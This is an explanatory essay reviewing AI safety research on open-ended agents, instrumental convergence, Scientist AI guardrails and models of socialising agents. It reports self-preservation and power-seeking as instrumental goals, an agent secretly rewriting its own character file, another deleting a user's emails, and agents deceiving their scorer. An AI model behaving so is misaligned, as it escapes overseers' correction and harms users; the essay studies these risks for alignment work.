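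However, being able to question a goal doesn't guarantee arriving at a better one. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, which Ecoffet and colleagues think has fairly strong philosophical support, almost any level of ability can go with almost any goal. The human example is also somewhat circular, because we approve of how human desires turned out but judge them by the values we ended up with. An AI system that escaped its designers' incentives would probably approve of its new goals too, whatever they were.

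Sheth and colleagues try to make the loss of control precise, using Hughes and colleagues' definition of an open-ended system as one whose products are both novel and learnable. Suppose an observer watches a system until time $t$ and then predicts what it will produce at a later time $s$. Call the expected error $L(t, s)$. The system is novel if

$$\text{for all } t < t' \text{ there is a } t^* > t' \text{ such that } L(t, t') < L(t, t^*),$$

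and learnable if

$$\text{for all } t < t' < t^*, \quad L(t, t^*) > L(t', t^*).$$

Suppose an agent makes a new picture out of blocks each day. Someone who stops watching on day 10 might predict day 11's picture with an error of 2 and day 30's with an error of 5. Someone who watches until day 20 might predict day 30's with an error of only 3. A television showing noise isn't open-ended by this definition, because watching it for longer doesn't improve the predictions.

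Sheth and colleagues therefore argue that a single safety test is not enough, since products that pass today may not be representative of later ones. That seems right, but the definition also supports repeated testing. The novelty condition describes an observer who has stopped watching, and under the learnability condition, an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting. Unpredictable products aren't necessarily harmful, either. Nobody can predict the next picture, but it will still be made of blocks. Sheth and colleagues accept that misalignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

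They also say that a fixed reward helps people predict what an agent will do. It does, but less than people might expect, as the agent that ran past the coin showed.

Self-formed goals are also harder to audit in practice. An auditor can compare an agent's behaviour with an assigned goal, but not with a goal that nobody stated. Repeating a run may not reveal why an agent developed a particular goal, because small early differences can send two runs in different directions, as they did on the island. Sheth and colleagues describe a reported case in which OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing its own character. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Because the instructions were in plain text, anyone comparing the file with the previous day's version could have found them after one night. Changes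 in a network's weights would have been much harder to read.

In another OpenClaw case, the agent deleted a user's emails after it shortened its working memory and lost an instruction to ask first. Sheth and colleagues use this as an example of unpredictability. But the agent was carrying out an assigned task, and it could have lost the instruction in the same way if it had chosen the goal itself.

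They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. They don't prove this, and a better automatic monitor could presumably make a fast system safer without making it less inventive. But some of their own remedies do reduce novelty. Keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, or limiting how much each product may differ from the last, would rule out some of the surprising discoveries that make open-ended search attractive.

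### Why almost any goal makes survival useful

One worry applies to both self-formed and assigned goals. An agent can't achieve much if it is switched off, and it can usually achieve more with more resources and control over its surroundings. So agents with very different final goals may share instrumental goals, such as staying on, acquiring resources and gaining power. Omohundro put forward this thesis, known as *instrumental convergence*, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012.

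How far the thesis holds depends on the goal. Suppose a full battery lets the robot on the nine-cell floor make 20 moves.

| The robot's goal | Is it useful to stay on? | Is it useful to recharge? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the ramp once, four moves away | For four moves | No |
| Climb the ramp as often as possible in 100 moves | Throughout | Yes, at least four times |
| Learn all it can about the floor | Until nothing is left to learn | Yes, if learning takes more than 20 moves |
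| Be switched off by noon | Only if it must help bring that about | No |

The designer might have assigned the second goal and the robot might have formed the third through curiosity, but both give the robot a reason to keep its battery charged. Whether a goal does this depends on how long it takes and what it requires, not on who chose it. The exceptions also show that "almost any goal" is too strong unless it means almost any ambitious, long-lasting goal.

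Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that people should manage instrumental tendencies rather than treat them as failures to be eliminated. The argument rests on Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*. Building a house requires bricks or something like them, although nothing in the nature of bricks requires them to become a house. Similarly, a robot must recharge to complete a 100-move task, although nothing in its materials makes it seek electricity. Fourie adds that some instrumental behaviour will arise by accident, when training, a user's request and the setting in which a system is used combine in ways that designers cannot fully anticipate.

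On this account, engineers should respond to a system's search for power by changing the conditions that make power useful, for example by having the system plan over shorter periods. They can't patch the behavior like a bug while leaving the goal and the environment unchanged. Fourie is clear that this view doesn't mean tolerating harm.

The advice to manage such tendencies rather than eliminate them is sensible, but managing a tendency can eliminate it. A robot may have no reason to look for a charger if its owner recharges it every night or if its task is short enough. Management also depends on people staying in charge. That is a reasonable assumption for a robot looking for a socket, but not for a system that could prevent its owners from changing its environment.

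Some self-formed goals make the problem worse. An agent rewarded for empowerment, or influence over what it later observes, seeks control even when control serves no other purpose. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) reports David Abel's proof that no agent can maximise both empowerment and *plasticity*, which measures how far what an agent observes influences what it does. An agent with the greatest possible control would therefore be less responsive to its observations than it could be, and people often correct a working agent through what it observes, such as an instruction to stop. But the proof only rules out having the maximum of both, so it doesn't imply that an agent with moderate control must ignore instructions.

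### Is agency itself the hazard?

Returning to assigned goals would not reassure Bengio and colleagues. An assigned goal can be ambiguous, and even a perfectly specified one can generalise wrongly. Self-preservation can be useful for pursuing both assigned and self-formed goals. They argue that the danger comes from combining great ability with agency, the capacity to change the world in pursuit of goals. Even ordinary human flaws could be disastrous in a system that can think faster than people and run many copies of itself.

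They propose a system called *Scientist AI* that only explains and predicts. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could suggest experiments to human researchers. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

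A predictor could still influence the world, since forecasting the winner of an election might help that candidate win. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or its answers have no effect. They would also train it on an objective that doesn't depend on the effects of its predictions, so that training doesn't encourage it to develop goals.

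One objection is that people want AI systems to do things, not just advise. Bengio and colleagues recognise this, which is partly why they propose the guardrail. They also suggest limiting what agents know, what actions they can take and how far ahead they plan. But someone has to tell the guardrail what counts as harm, so the problem of incomplete definitions returns. It may be less serious here because a guardrail with no goals has no reason to search for gaps in the definition, as an agent pursuing a badly defined goal will, though the agent it watches might still find them.

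### Cannell and Byrnes on where human values come from

If agents form their own goals, it matters which drives would lead them to anything like human values. Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, who both write about AI safety, debated this at length in blog comments. Byrnes later set out where they agreed and disagreed in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*.

Cannell believes that a general learning system, driven by curiosity and empowerment and tempered by empathy, explains most of human behaviour. Drives such as hunger are soon satisfied, so they can't account for much of what people learn. He also doesn't think people need a separate drive for social status. Once a child understands that other people have beliefs and can be influenced, a drive for empowerment will lead the child to try to influence them, and status is roughly a measure of how much influence someone has.

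Culture supplies the longer-term goals. Cannell expects early human-level AI systems to absorb these goals from human data instead of inventing a culture of their own. The systems' values would then mostly fall within the wide range people already have.

Byrnes thinks that evolution built most human motives directly, and revenge is one of his examples. People usually seek it without calculating that a vengeful reputation will benefit them, and some pursue it even when it wrecks everything else they want. Cannell replied that revenge results from planning while angry. He accepted that anger at injustice is innate, but thought that a few simple emotions could explain what Byrnes attributed to many separate instincts.

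Cannell had said that human values are not very different from those of any practical learning agent, but he also agreed that someone could build a competent agent with neither anger nor empathy. Byrnes saw this as a contradiction. Cannell answered that by "values" he meant learned, long-term aims such as saving the world, not basic drives. So part of the dispute was about the meaning of "values".

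They also disagreed about whether curiosity would lead an agent to take an interest in people. Byrnes pointed out that an agent could satisfy its curiosity by running Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton that produces endlessly complicated patterns, in its head forever. He thinks babies have innate circuits that draw their attention to faces and speech, and that an AI system would need something similar. Cannell replied that babies hear so much speech that any good learner would pick it up, and that innate detectors probably only speed this up. An agent seeking empowerment would also have little use for patterns in its head, because they wouldn't help it affect the world.

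That is a good answer to the Rule 110 example, but it explains only why an agent would pay attention to people, not why it would care about them. An agent might study people closely to control them. Byrnes noted that some sociopaths understand honour perfectly well but aren't moved by it.

There is some biological evidence for innate social drives. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes says rodent studies have clearly established that small groups of neurons, especially in the hypothalamus, can produce innate social reactions. He expects to find similar circuits behind the human wish to be liked. The rodent studies make this plausible but don't show that the wish to be liked has its own circuit. Cannell also questioned whether a genetic influence on status-seeking would show that status-seeking is innate, since genes might instead affect how strongly curiosity or empowerment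 drives a person in general.

Cannell and Byrnes disagreed less about safety than their theories suggest. Neither believed that curiosity, empowerment and culture would be enough to make an AI system safe. Cannell called curiosity and empowerment "completely unsafe by themselves" and said that a system would also need something like empathy. Byrnes agreed, but worried that designers wouldn't know how to build this in, or would leave it out to see what happened.

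Cannell proposed having an AI system maximise *other* agents' empowerment, so that it tries to keep people's options open without needing a full list of what they value. He acknowledged that a system that maximised only your long-term empowerment would always favour keeping $100 over spending it on a good meal, because spending it leaves you with fewer options. He thought designers could model such short-term pleasures separately. That would bring back some of the work of specifying what people want, though perhaps the easier part.

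### When curiosity competes with care

In another discussion, Byrnes argued that a drive for curiosity makes an AI system harder to keep aligned with human interests. He imagined being trapped in a burning house while an AI system decides whether to save him. The system cares about his welfare, but it is also curious about how people behave when they are on fire.

The formula that adds curiosity to an outside reward shows how this could happen. Suppose a rescue earns an outside reward of 1 and teaches the system nothing, while watching earns only an intrinsic reward of 0.4. If the weight on curiosity, $\beta$, is 1, the rescue scores higher, 1 to 0.4. If $\beta$ is 3, watching scores higher, 1.2 to 1. A reward for learning fades once a situation becomes familiar, so the conflict would be sharpest in new situations, which emergencies often are.

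Another commenter objected that the system needs curiosity to consider all the ways of saving him. Byrnes replied that this confuses wanting to save someone with being good at it. A system that wanted to save him would look for information because it was useful, just as Byrnes has read extremely boring books for the sake of something he cared about. He compared the objection to insisting that a chess program needs a special drive to protect its queen. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, had no such drive and played very well.

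Byrnes thinks curiosity is probably essential early in training, before a system knows enough to tell which information will be useful. Developers might be able to switch it off later. But what an agent learns while it is curious could outlast the reward for curiosity, much as Brown and Young's maze agents kept valuing black objects after black stopped earning reward. Developers would need to test for this before assuming that switching off curiosity also removes its effects.

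### Safe playgrounds

If some risk will always remain, people have to decide how much to accept and where. Van Lier and colleagues compare this to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, but the designer can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. They argue that the remaining risk from a robot is acceptable only if it is limited, the robot's makers can justify it to the people who bear it, and the assessment can change when circumstances do. Playground equipment that was once safe, for instance, has begun to burn children as summers get hotter. Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in stages, testing them in public settings before anyone uses them at home.

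*Is this machine playing?* similarly warns that training an agent only to play could weaken its tendency to follow instructions, and with it people's ability to control the agent. The paper recommends developing play alongside existing safety methods, with extra monitoring and containment while the agent is free to choose its own activities. An agent should explore in places built for the purpose, such as the paper's simulated island, which records everything the agent does. Everywhere else, it should follow instructions strictly, including when it is driving a car on the road or controlling a robot in a factory.

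This requires an agent that can stop playing when someone tells it to. The island agents worked on goals the researchers assigned at the start of a new session, but the researchers never interrupted an agent during its own project to see whether it would abandon the project.

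## Can agents be socialised into good conduct?

An agent working on its own project may be told to stop, and an agent with an assigned task may find that the task conflicts with a rule. Each must then choose between finishing and obeying. A designer could settle every such case in advance, or let the agent learn from people which choice they approve of. Brennan and colleagues call this kind of learning *socialisation* and built a mathematical model to work out when it succeeds and how long it lasts.

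### Why a mixture grows fastest

The model follows a *lineage*, meaning all the copies of one agent. Suppose the agent is an assistant that receives requests to send out documents. In each generation, every copy gets the same kind of request and either sends the document (the task action) or withholds it (the conduct action). People then reward one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves $m$ copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

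Suppose people reward the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%. A copy that always sends the document earns the reward 80% of the time, which is the best a single copy can do. But if every copy behaves like this, the lineage dies out in the first generation in which people reward conduct, which is on average the fifth.

A lineage can protect itself by dividing its copies. If a share $f$ takes the task action, the lineage grows by a factor of $mf$ when people reward the task and $m(1-f)$ when they reward conduct. Let $p$ be the share of generations in which people reward the task. Over a long run of $T$ generations, the lineage grows by a factor of about

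$$m^T f^{pT}(1-f)^{(1-p)T}.$$

Taking the logarithm and dividing by $T$ gives the growth rate per generation:

$$G(f) = \ln m + p\ln f + (1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

The slope of this function is $p/f - (1-p)/(1-f)$, which is positive when $f$ is below $p$ and negative when $f$ is above it. Growth is therefore highest when $f = p$, so the fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies send the document. The growth that any other mixture gives up is

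$$G(p) - G(f) = p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards and the choices, the same measure that defines information gain. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A lineage that divides its copies 90/10 loses $0.8\ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.1)$, or about 0.044 nats, per generation. After 100 generations, it is only about 1% as large as a lineage that matched the rewards.

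The table shows what happens over ten generations if people reward the task in eight of them and each successful copy leaves two.

| Share of copies that take the task action | Chance that a copy earns the reward | Final size, as a multiple of the starting size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

A copy in the matching lineage earns the reward with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, which is less often than a copy that always does the task. The lineage still grows faster because some of its copies survive whatever the verdict. John Kelly's 1956 rule for gamblers follows the same logic. Under this rule, a gambler makes wealth grow fastest in the long run by dividing it among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

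### Three ways to set the mixture

A designer rarely knows how often people will reward each action. Brennan and colleagues compare three policies in a simulated world of 144 equally common situations. Each situation has task stakes $u_T$, such as the urgency of a request, and conduct stakes $u_C$, such as the sensitivity of a document. Both range from 0.25 to 3. In the 60 situations where the conduct stakes are at least 2, people never reward the task.

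The *task-only policy* always takes the task action. In this world its lineage lasts 1.6 generations on average.

The *fixed-weight policy* weighs the two stakes against each other and takes the task action with probability

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_T u_T - \theta_C u_C)}}.$$

The best weights for this world, $\theta_T = 2.18$ and $\theta_C = 2.98$, still lose 0.074 nats per generation because a valuable enough task can outweigh any rule. When the conduct stakes are 2.5, people never want the assistant to send the document. But the policy sends it less than 1% of the time if the task stakes are 1, about 29% of the time if they are 3, and over 99% of the time if they are 6. Setting $\theta_T$ to zero would make urgency irrelevant, but the assistant would then send a document at most half of the time, even where people almost always want it to.

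The *learned policy* counts. If the assistant has met a situation $n$ times and people rewarded the task in $k$ of them, it takes the task action with probability

$$f = \frac{1+k}{2+n}.$$

It starts at 50%. After ten encounters in which people rewarded the task eight times, it rises to 75%, and after ten with no rewards, it falls to about 8%. The formula doesn't include the stakes, so urgency alone can't lead the assistant to break a learned rule. On average, the learned policy overtook the best fixed weights after about 1,260 generations, or nine encounters with each situation. After 20,000 generations it lost only 0.005 nats.

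Even then, in one simulated run the learned policy broke the rule more often than the fixed-weight policy in 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward the task. In one of those situations, the learned policy broke it 0.7% of the time and the fixed-weight policy 0.02%. The learned policy also has no guidance in a situation it hasn't encountered, where it goes back to 50%. It can use its experience of similar situations, but only if something specifies which situations are similar.

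Brennan and colleagues prove that selection can produce the same result without any individual agent learning, among many lineages that each keep a fixed mixture. If the mixtures start out evenly spread, the population's average choice follows the counting formula exactly, because lineages with unsuitable mixtures shrink.

### How later training undoes socialisation

Like the learner that internalised its caregiver's approval, a socialised agent can go on behaving well after people stop rewarding it. But developers may later train it in a *sandbox*, a test environment where an automated scorer rewards only finishing the task. Suppose people never reward the task in some situation, and the agent has met that situation $d$ times among people. After $n$ further encounters in the sandbox, it breaks the rule with probability

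$$f = \frac{1+n}{2+d+n}.$$

This reaches one half when $n = d$, so reversing the agent's usual choice takes as many sandbox encounters as people needed to teach it.

The first violation comes much sooner. While $n$ is small compared with $d$, the chance of a violation at the $n$th encounter is roughly $n/d$. Adding these chances over the first $n$ encounters gives about $n^2/2d$, so the probability of no violation by then is about $e^{-n^2/2d}$. This probability falls to one half when $n = \sqrt{2d\ln 2}$.

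| Encounters among people | Sandbox encounters until the agent breaks the rule half of the time | Sandbox encounters until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

These figures assume that someone checks one copy at each encounter. If someone checks 100 copies, the last figure falls from 37 to 4. Extensive socialisation therefore protects an agent's usual behaviour much better than it prevents isolated violations. This makes it a poor safeguard when a single violation, such as leaking one document, is enough to cause the harm.

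All this assumes that the agent never forgets. A forgetful agent might move a tenth of the way towards each new verdict. Seven sandbox encounters would then be enough to make it break the rule more than half the time, however long people had taught it. Forgetting also helps the agent recover quickly from the sandbox and keep up when people change their minds, but its good conduct lasts only as long as people keep rewarding it.

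### When to forbid an action instead

A designer who is confident about a rule can start the agent as if it had already seen people reward conduct many times. The more of these imaginary observations the agent starts with, the less its later experience changes it. With infinitely many, the rule becomes a hard prohibition. The table shows what happens over 139 encounters with one situation, first if the designer is right that people never reward the task there, then if people reward it 5% of the time.

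| How the agent starts | Designer right: expected violations by one copy | Designer right: chance that none of 100 copies commits a violation | Designer wrong: chance that a group of 100 copies survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no leaning | 4.5 | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| As if it had seen 10,000 rewards for conduct | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| With a hard prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

A prohibition is the better choice when the designer is sure of the rule, especially when one violation would lead a regulator or operator to shut down every copy. Where people's judgements are uncertain or may change, an agent that can learn is safer. No option in the table does well in both cases. An instruction never to send a document counts as a prohibition in this sense only if the agent never sends it.

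Brennan and colleagues consider a compromise in which the agent starts out 99% sure that people never reward the task, but drops that belief the first time they do. Over the same 139 encounters, one copy would commit only about 0.01 violations. Unfortunately, a single misleading reward in a sandbox would also destroy the belief, after which the agent would be as easy to corrupt as one that started with no leaning.

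### Do neural networks behave like this?

Real agents don't keep a tally for each situation, so Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in the same 144-situation world. Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward, while others learned by reinforcement to repeat rewarded actions. Networks of each kind trained either on only the latest observation or, using a technique called replay, on random samples from their whole history. The networks spent 20,000 generations among people and then 3,000 generations in a sandbox.

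| What the network learned to do | Training data | Growth lost after training among people (nats) | Chance of breaking a rule after the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the reward | Whole history | 0.0011 | 12% |
| Predict the reward | Latest observation | 0.13 | Over 99% |
| Repeat rewarded actions | Whole history | 1.1 | 0.01% or less |
| Repeat rewarded actions | Latest observation | 1.3 | 100% |

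The network that predicted rewards and replayed its history behaved much like the counting formula, which gave a 13% chance of a violation after the sandbox. The network also reproduced the theory's two patterns as the length of socialisation varied. With ten times as much socialisation, its usual choice took about nine times as long to reverse, but its first violation took only about three times as long to occur.

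Reinforcement learning is closer than the other method to how developers train many language-model agents, and it did not produce matching. Those networks learned to almost always choose the action people rewarded more often, which is best for an individual copy but very bad for the lineage's growth. With replay, however, such a network almost never broke a rule, even after the sandbox, presumably because most of its record still favoured good conduct in those situations. It lost far more growth than the predicting network with replay, but behaved better.

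The reinforcement network with replay did not maintain its good conduct at higher stakes. The researchers raised the task stakes to 6, twice the highest value in training, while keeping the conduct stakes high enough that people would never reward the task. The network broke the rule 69% of the time, compared with 9% for the predicting network with replay. Giving a predicting network without replay an extra input that marked the forbidden situations raised its violations at these stakes from 8% to 43% on average, though the result varied greatly between runs.

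Brennan and colleagues have not tried this with a language model. They propose training an open-weight model on human feedback and in a sandbox, trying both orders, and then raising the value of the task while keeping the rule the same. If violations rose with the task's value, the model would be behaving like the fixed-weight policy.

### Where the assumptions matter

Matching is best only because every copy faces the same verdict. This happens when a platform enforces one policy on all copies, whereas customers who each judge their own copy give separate verdicts. If every verdict were separate, a lineage that always did the task would keep 80% of its copies in every generation, and no other mixture would grow faster. If the copies share a verdict in half of the generations, the best share of copies doing the task is about 88%. If they share a verdict in one generation out of ten, the best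 share is 97%.

The result also depends on unsuccessful copies leaving no descendants. Suppose copies that break a rule still leave 10% as many descendants as successful ones. The best share for the task then rises from 80% to $0.8/(1-0.1)$, or about 89%. If they leave 20% as many, the penalty is so weak that the fastest-growing lineage breaks the rule every time, even though people reward conduct in a fifth of generations.

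Leniency towards refusals has the opposite effect. If copies that refuse a rewarded task leave half as many descendants as successful ones, and rule-breakers leave none, refusing every time is best unless people reward the task more than half the time. An agent that learned how often people reward the task, and refused whenever that was below half, could keep a rule without exception and still abandon it after enough contrary evidence. In a sandbox, the delay before its first violation would grow in proportion to its earlier socialisation, rather than to the square root. This seems a more promising design than matching, provided the people who run the agents don't punish caution as severely as misconduct.

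The model's most important assumption is that people reward good conduct. If users reward an assistant for leaking documents, the same process will socialise it into leaking them. Another is that agents can't influence how they are judged, but OpenAI's agents in the 2026 incident tried hard to deceive their scorer.

Even with honest verdicts, matching is a strange standard of conduct. If people approve of sending a certain kind of document 80% of the time, a fifth of the copies in the ideal lineage refuse to send it, for reasons unrelated to their users. This protects the lineage without helping the users. An assistant that asked for permission would often do better, but Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the model includes only two actions.

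### Following local norms without shared values

Brennan and colleagues reduce people's judgements in each situation to one number. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, start instead from disagreement. They reject the idea that people's values would converge if everyone knew more and had longer to think. They argue that societies work despite conflicting values because laws, courts and everyday norms keep the conflicts under control. They conclude that AI systems should learn what is appropriate in each setting, and that nobody needs to find values that everyone shares.

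Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour normative if the members of a community, including strangers, customarily approve of it or disapprove of its opposite. Some norms are explicit, such as a ban on insulting users, and a developer can write them into an AI system's instructions. Others, such as how close to stand to someone, are hard to put into words, so a system has to learn them from examples and reactions.

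In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give the example of legislators from opposing parties, who can debate, compromise and pass laws without agreeing on values because they follow the same procedures. They propose giving AI systems information about their setting, letting communities customise them, having them keep learning from approval and disapproval, and having several overlapping authorities govern them.

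The first of these proposals would also help in Brennan and colleagues' model. Suppose comedy writers always reward an assistant for a rude joke, customers of a technical helpline never do, and the two settings are equally common. An assistant that can't tell them apart sees people reward rudeness half of the time. Its best policy is to be rude half of the time, and half of its copies disappear in every generation. An assistant that knows the setting loses no copies. Some apparent disagreements about values therefore come from missing information about the setting, although people in the same setting can disagree too. However, learning about a user's setting may mean collecting private data.

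The theory's most recent version also has no reward function. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people act by completing a pattern, as a language model does, implicitly answering the question, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" On this account, people's tastes form through experience and culture, and no modeller has to write them down. But the theory starts with people who have already absorbed a culture, so it moves the question of origins back a step, as in the regress argument.

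Appropriate behaviour isn't always good. Leibo and colleagues point out that many people once considered slavery appropriate. A system that only followed local norms would have had no reason to object to it.

A capable system might also manipulate or ignore people's disapproval. Leibo and colleagues reply that societies should build decentralised ways of giving feedback that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, and should prevent any person or system from gaining overwhelming power. This is reasonable, but they don't explain how to do it. Members of the legislature follow its procedures partly because no faction can overrule the others. Similarly, a system that didn't share people's values might stop following their norms once it could do so safely.

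### What people still have to specify

Each approach leaves different decisions to people.

| Approach | What people must specify | What experience supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Task-only policy | The task | Nothing |
| Fixed weights | Both objectives and how much each counts | Nothing |
| Hard prohibition | The forbidden action and where the ban applies | Nothing |
| Socialisation | The learning rule, the starting assumptions, which situations count as the same, and whose verdicts decide which copies survive | How often to put conduct before the task in each situation |
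| Appropriateness | Basic safeguards, who may customise a system, whose disapproval counts, and how quickly new norms take effect | Local norms |

Deciding whose disapproval counts is hard. In 2016 a group of users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to produce offensive language, and Tay had no way to judge which users to trust. Leibo and colleagues recommend testing systems against coordinated attacks of this kind. They also suggest that a system could learn a new norm but not act on it until the norm has passed safety checks.

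Someone must also decide how much communities may change an agent's norms. Leibo and colleagues propose that the company providing the underlying model maintain basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards, while communities adapt the rest. An extremist network could then instruct its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. A powerful company would have to either overrule a community's norms or let its model spread the denial. Leibo and colleagues say that no single answer will fit every such case, and suggest involving the affected communities in setting the limits.
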